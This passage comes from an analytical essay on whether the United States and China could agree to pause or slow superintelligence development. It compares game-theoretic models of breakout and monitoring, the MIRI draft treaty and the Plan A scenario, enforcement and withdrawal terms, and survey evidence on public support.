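| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

If the rival discovers a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheating state gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 per cent. As the time available to respond shrinks, monitoring has to be more intensive to provide that chance, so it costs more. Each state gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so it will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, the cost reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, both states would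 prefer a race to paying for the monitoring.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

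Equal safety research makes the pause safer, so both states value the pause more and will give up more to protect it, provided they can verify the research at little extra cost. The limit of 31.8 months with cheaper monitoring arises instead because the planned pause lasts 36 months, and a state that cheats near the end no longer has time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

The last row is the most worrying for the United States and China. A follower that is six months behind but has equal computing power can catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for the agreement to begin at the original price of monitoring. If China succeeded in building its own chip industry, an agreement would need cheaper monitoring or a faster response.

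### How far to trust the dates

Gan states that these dates are not forecasts. He chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and changing them moves the dates a great deal. In his game, the risk of catastrophe when both states race is 40 per cent, but in the scenario he uses elsewhere in the paper it is 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, a state that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter a breakout. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and in this scenario cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

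A 32 per cent chance of discovery may deter a calculating government, but one that tries a breakout anyway has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. A state that feared for its survival would probably want a better chance of detecting one. Gan's monitoring cost also covers only resources. It leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

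A successful breakout may not decide the contest either. In Gan's calibration, a leader that waits for the scheduled restart still reaches the highest level of capability first, in month 39.6. A breakout is valuable only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to attack or make threats.

The safety benefit of a mutual pause depends heavily on whether the first state to finish makes the other's programme harmless. Gan estimates that a 24-month pause would lower the risk of catastrophe to 7 per cent if it does, but that the risk would be 79 per cent if the second state carries on regardless.

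Still, the basic mechanism is convincing. As long as chips accumulate and a secret programme can use them, a later breakout will be faster. Firms would also need chips to go on adopting existing AI during a pause, and a government could secretly use the same chips for training. A pause that allows this adoption may cost little, but it needs stronger monitoring than one that stops the construction of data centres.

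### Perceived risk and divided governments

Governments act on the risk they perceive, which may be higher or lower than the actual risk. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising since 2023. They point to open letters, opinion polls, a declaration that 28 countries signed at a summit in Britain, and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Much of this evidence concerns researchers and the public rather than governments. The official evidence is also dated, since it includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

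Two of the preprint's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Some of the evidence of rising fear comes from the institute's letter and polling. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed. Anyone can check the algebra, so the affiliation matters more for the claim that governments may be closer to wanting a moratorium than people assume. Even *The Selfish Moratorium*, the team's essay for general readers from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that the major powers still seem to think racing is worth the risk.

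The two governments may also perceive different levels of risk. Suppose the United States puts C at 4 and China puts it at 2, with W at 1 as in the first example. The United States would pause if China did, but China would race against a paused United States, so both would race. An agreement therefore depends on the government that perceives less risk, and a warning that persuades only one of them may not change the outcome.

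The models also treat each state as a single actor. A company's chief executive, a general and a president can have very different ideas of how much a catastrophe would harm them, and none of them would bear all of the nation's losses or receive all of its gains. Even if most citizens supported a pause, the officials negotiating it might not see the winner's advantage as any smaller.

### Survival, position and profit

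In these models, a government that pauses is acting on a security motive, because C stands for survival and W mostly for a state's position relative to its rival. The essay says that its argument "is not a moral appeal", and it is not mainly an economic one either. A government may expect ASI to be extremely profitable and still pause. In Jones's model, the trade-off is between extinction risk and growth, but here a state also weighs extinction risk against the danger of living under a rival's power.

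Whether two frightened states reach an agreement can still depend on money. In Gan's example, each state gains 1.5 from a mutual pause, of which 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. Gan counts development as an expense and does not subtract any income it brings. If sales earned back half of that 0.6, his formulas imply that a state would need 13.6 months to respond to a breakout. The agreement could not start, because a state has only 12 months to respond on its first day.

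If development earned nothing, the states would have the full 1.5 to spend on monitoring, as in Gan's original example. But a successful breakout would still be worth 3.2, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement, because most of a breakout's value comes from control over the rival.

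## What terms could make restraint worth more to both sides than racing?

An agreement has to offer each government more than it expects from racing, and that depends on how each one rates its chances.

Suppose the benefits of a safe ASI are worth 1 in total and the winner of a race takes all of them. Suppose also that a race between the United States and China has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and that the United States wins 70 per cent of the time otherwise. Racing is then worth 0.49 to the United States (0.7 × 0.7) and 0.21 to China (0.7 × 0.3). If an agreement removed the danger, they could divide the whole 1, and any American share between 49 and 79 per cent would leave both better off than racing. An equal split would give the United States only 0.01 more than racing.

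Optimism about winning can make agreement impossible. If both governments put the risk at 10 per cent, but the Americans think they have a 90 per cent chance of winning and the Chinese think they have a 40 per cent chance, racing is worth 0.81 to the Americans and 0.36 to the Chinese. Those add up to more than 1, so no division could satisfy both.

### Two plans for an agreement

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders expect ASI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning the training of any AI system with more than 10^24 calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Developers could train freely below 10^22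 calculations. Between the two limits, they would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The ban might last for decades.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes Plan A, a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They inspect each other's data centres, make companies publish their research methods, and raise a joint ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work on safety. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes co-author Larsen as wanting the transition to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

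| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Size of training runs, plus a ban on some research | Capability, under a ceiling that rises over time |
| American lead | Given up | Given up in algorithms, kept in computing power |
| What China gets | Equal vetoes and an end to the American lead | American research methods and time to catch up |
| What other countries get | Supervised computing power and help with costs | Data centres, access to AI and a share of the income |
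| Who decides on changes | The United States and China, by consensus | Mostly left to negotiators |

### Access, trade and penalties

A state loses less income by stopping if it keeps access to safe applications. Under the MIRI draft, people could go on using existing models, and a technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests from the limits. The United States and China already have such systems, so these terms would only reduce their losses. A country with few chips, however, would gain from receiving supervised computing power in return for joining. In an essay on countries that stay out of the treaty, MIRI suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, while richer members help poorer ones with the cost of monitoring.

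The obvious incentive to offer China is advanced chips. Selling them would also earn the United States money, but China could keep the chips after breaking the agreement and train whatever AI it liked. Plan A proposes chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. The United States could then end the benefit by withholding the code. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, accepts that someone might hack this mechanism. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he suggests also putting new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them with less risk of starting a world war.

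Kokotajlo thinks export controls on chips have probably made cooperation less likely. His main worry is smuggling, because a government that has lost track of its own chips can't prove that it has no secret project. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that tight controls have been very successful and that Chinese companies have stayed close only through talent, loopholes and copying.

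In the earlier example, controls that raised the American chance of winning from 70 to 80 per cent would lower the smallest share China would accept from 21 to 14 per cent and raise the smallest share the United States would accept from 49 to 56 per cent. The range of splits acceptable to both would be no wider, and an equal split would no longer be enough for the United States. Controls can therefore get the United States better terms, but they don't by themselves make an agreement more attractive to both sides.

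Plan A also tries to weaken the economic motive for racing by promising enormous growth without it. In the scenario, output roughly doubles every year, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37, and the government pays everyone a dividend. These figures come from the economic model of Kokotajlo's team. If Jones and Tonetti are right about weak links, there could be far less income to share for decades.

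Rapid growth could upset the balance between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the plan, gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start. Plan A therefore has governments cap growth at one doubling a year. They would give up income from systems they consider safe so that neither country overtakes the other, and a finance ministry might find that harder to accept than a ban on dangerous systems.

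Other countries could undo a bargain between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years. MIRI proposes that members deny outsiders chips and the machines that make them, ban imports of their AI services and impose sanctions if necessary. Like the trade measures in the Montreal Protocol, the import ban would also protect companies in member countries from competitors that don't follow the rules, so the protected companies would have less reason to lobby against joining.

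The threat is credible for now because only a few firms can make advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing them. But such penalties are aimed at smaller countries. If the United States or China left, the other would have to impose the penalty largely at its own expense, on a state that either controls much of the chip supply or is building its own.

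### Can a promise to share power be kept?

Under the MIRI draft, an executive council whose first members are the United States and China takes every important decision by consensus. The technical body may tighten a limit in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it. Each country's veto protects it from changes that favour the other. But a government that comes to think a limit is too strict can't loosen it without its rival's consent, and may decide to leave the agreement.

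Sharing the AI itself would go further by directly reducing the winner's advantage, since neither side would come second. A commentary from LawAI describes a joint American and Chinese laboratory that would build one base model and adapt it into a version for each country. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because even the best model is of little use to a country that can run only a tiny fraction as many copies as its rival.

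But whoever controls ASI might no longer need to honour the bargain. Suppose each country in the earlier example has been promised half the benefits and would get nothing if its rival broke the promise. China, which expects 0.21 from racing, should accept if it is at least 42 per cent sure of getting its half. The United States, which expects 0.49, would have to be at least 98 per cent sure. A promise to share later is therefore less persuasive to the country that is ahead, even if the two countries trust each other equally.

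Both plans therefore try to give each country some leverage over the other before ASI exists. In Plan A, that leverage is the threat to destroy the rival's new data centres. The threat matters because, as in Gan's example, countries would keep adding chips during the slowdown. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times faster. At that rate, if the agreement collapsed in 2040, progress that would once have taken a year could take less than a day.

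Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between racing with its data centres intact and responding in a way that would probably make it lose them too. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would be a large part of the physical economy. Nuclear deterrence relies on fear of retaliation to prevent a first strike, but here that fear would discourage the strike that is supposed to enforce the deal.

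Forethought suggests, as one fix, letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would plainly conflict with the understanding that Bessent described in Shenzhen. Forethought would prefer to stop building chips and factories and let software improve slowly, so that a collapse of the deal would be less dangerous. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and Forethought concedes that gaining capability through more computing power is probably safer. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post by one of Plan A's authors, agrees that a breakdown of the deal seems a bigger danger than a hidden project.

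### Leaving the agreement and ending it

A government will join more readily if it can leave, but when leaving is easy, governments can rely less on each other's promises. Finke recommends limiting training for a fixed period. A new organisation, set up at the start, would work out the conditions for safely raising the limit in steps. Governments could then sign before they agree on what safety would require.

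A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Finke bases this on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far, which took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started to build one. The notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Under the much stricter MIRI draft, a departing country would have twelve months to help disable its own large computing clusters, and it could face sabotage if it then raced for ASI.

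Finke's terms require less trust at the beginning, which suits a government that is unsure how dangerous AI is. But a developer that expected the limit to expire could spend the period buying chips and lobbying against renewal. The MIRI terms remove that temptation, but a country that had disabled its clusters could not resume the race, so the right to leave would be worth little. Arms control treaties normally allow withdrawal, so governments may refuse to sign an agreement that is so hard to leave.

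Neither approach settles who would judge whether AI had become safe. An expert council might care mostly about extinction while a member government worried about unemployment, or the council might be more cautious than its members. Plan A leaves even more open. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains in detail how governments would see one another's computing power but includes no procedure for deciding how to respond to what they saw.

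### Would China gain more than the United States?

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that such treaties will never bind illiberal states, which would use American restraint to catch up with or overtake the United States. They also expect governments to refuse the access to models and code that monitoring would require.

The historical record supports them only in part. The Soviet Union cheated on a massive scale under the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, but it destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty, which had them. (The United States later accused Russia of building a new missile that violated the treaty, and withdrew in 2019.) Verification seems to have mattered as well as the type of government. Their point about access is stronger. Counting chips reveals fairly little, but the MIRI draft would require developers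 to let inspectors see all the code and data for every training run above the lower limit.

The concern about catching up is also well founded. A limit below the level of today's best models puts everyone at the same level, and Scher and colleagues admit that their draft gives up the American lead. Astral Codex Ten expects China to like Plan A because a country that is losing gains from an enforced tie. Forethought estimates that if the deal failed and the new data centres were left intact, the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's computing power by 2040 and China 20 per cent. If both sides carried out the threat to destroy those data centres and fell back on chips stored since before the deal, the shares would be 80 and 8 per cent. China would therefore be much stronger after a collapse if neither side carried out the threat. In either case it would keep the algorithms it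 had learned.

Friedman concludes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the same features that make Plan A attractive to Beijing would make it unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better verification cannot help if no division of the benefits satisfies both sides.

Kokotajlo replies that negotiators could change the terms, for example by guaranteeing the United States a larger advantage in computing power in return for publishing its algorithms. He also thinks that keeping the algorithms secret is worth less than Americans suppose, because Chinese companies already copy much of what American ones do and Chinese spies have probably penetrated the leading laboratories. The copying is partly visible in public products, but he is assuming the extent of the spying. If he is right,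 publishing would give up secrecy that the United States was already losing.

The disagreement depends heavily on how dangerous the race is. McBride and Thierer consider warnings of catastrophe overblown, and if they are right, the United States would be giving up a lead for nothing. A government that feared a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe could give up part of its lead and still be better off. Forethought criticizes Plan A but thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

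Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because it is winning. He also suspects that Chinese leaders don't take loss of control very seriously and think time is on their side. This resembles the second version of the earlier example, in which both sides are too optimistic for any division to work. The plan puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

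### What moral argument adds

Bargaining theory shows which divisions both sides would prefer to a race, but not which one they will choose. If any American share from 49 to 79 per cent would leave both sides better off than racing, the two governments could argue for years over the exact figure. A shared idea of fairness can help them settle on one. Appeals to fairness can also make agreement harder, because each side will favour the principle that suits it. China could ask for equal shares, while the United States could say that the country that did most of the work deserves more.

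Fairness matters even more to countries that have little to bargain with. Sharing safe applications would partly meet the Chinese demand that everyone benefit from AI. It would also give poorer members a reason to stay in the treaty when the leading powers gained more from it.

Moral argument could also help deter cheating. Finke assumes that members could not shut down one another's data centres, so he expects reputation to be their main reason to comply. A government's reputation suffers more if people see its breach as a wrong done to everyone than as underhand dealing. But as Finke points out, reputation is most valuable to a state that will keep trading with others. A government that expected ASI to make it self-sufficient would have little reason to care what its former partners thought.

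In democracies, moral arguments may win votes for a treaty, as they did for abolition. Finke cites polls that suggest public support for limits on AI in the United States and Britain, but there is little evidence from most other countries. Respondents also give up nothing by supporting limits in a poll, so experiments that vary the argument or the price of limits are more informative.

For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and tested how different arguments about AI competition affected their views. Some respondents read a case for staying ahead of China, some read that an arms race could lead to catastrophic accidents, and others read an appeal to common humanity. A control group read no argument. They were then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether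 it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The arguments had little effect, except that the warning about accidents reduced support for more military investment.

This is modest evidence that a security argument persuades Americans better than a moral one. But the messages were only a paragraph long, and people read them years before any AI system had broken into another company. The experiment also did not test an economic argument for restraint.

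Research on climate agreements offers more evidence about terms. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve's *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013) surveyed about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Each respondent compared pairs of imaginary treaties that differed at random in six features, including the cost to households, how countries shared that cost, how many countries took part and what happened to those that missed their targets. Because the features varied independently, Bechtel and Scheve could estimate how each one affected support.

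People preferred climate treaties that were cheaper, divided the cost fairly, included more countries and imposed a small penalty for failure. The pattern was similar in all four countries, although their overall support for climate action differed.

*Interests, Norms and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods*, a later article by Bechtel, Federica Genovese and Scheve, compared self-interest with moral attitudes. People who worked in polluting industries were 7 percentage points less likely to support climate cooperation than people in cleaner ones. People who showed altruism or a willingness to cooperate when others did were about 10 points more supportive. The comparison is observational, but moral attitudes seem to matter at least as much as a direct economic stake.

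Some lessons from climate treaties probably carry over to AI. A voter who dislikes paying for a climate treaty that others ignore will surely dislike a halt that China ignores, so wide membership and visible penalties should help win support. Fair terms may also be easier to defend in public than a secret concession that later leaks.

However, an AI treaty would differ greatly from a climate treaty. A country that cheats on a climate treaty saves money, but one that cheats on an AI treaty might end up dominating the others, and fear of that could overwhelm a preference for fairness. The climate surveys also gave respondents a known monthly cost, whereas restraint on AI would mostly mean giving up income that people never had. And none of the respondents lived in China, where leaders don't have to win elections, so a treaty designed to please Western voters would still need terms that the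 Chinese leadership preferred to racing.
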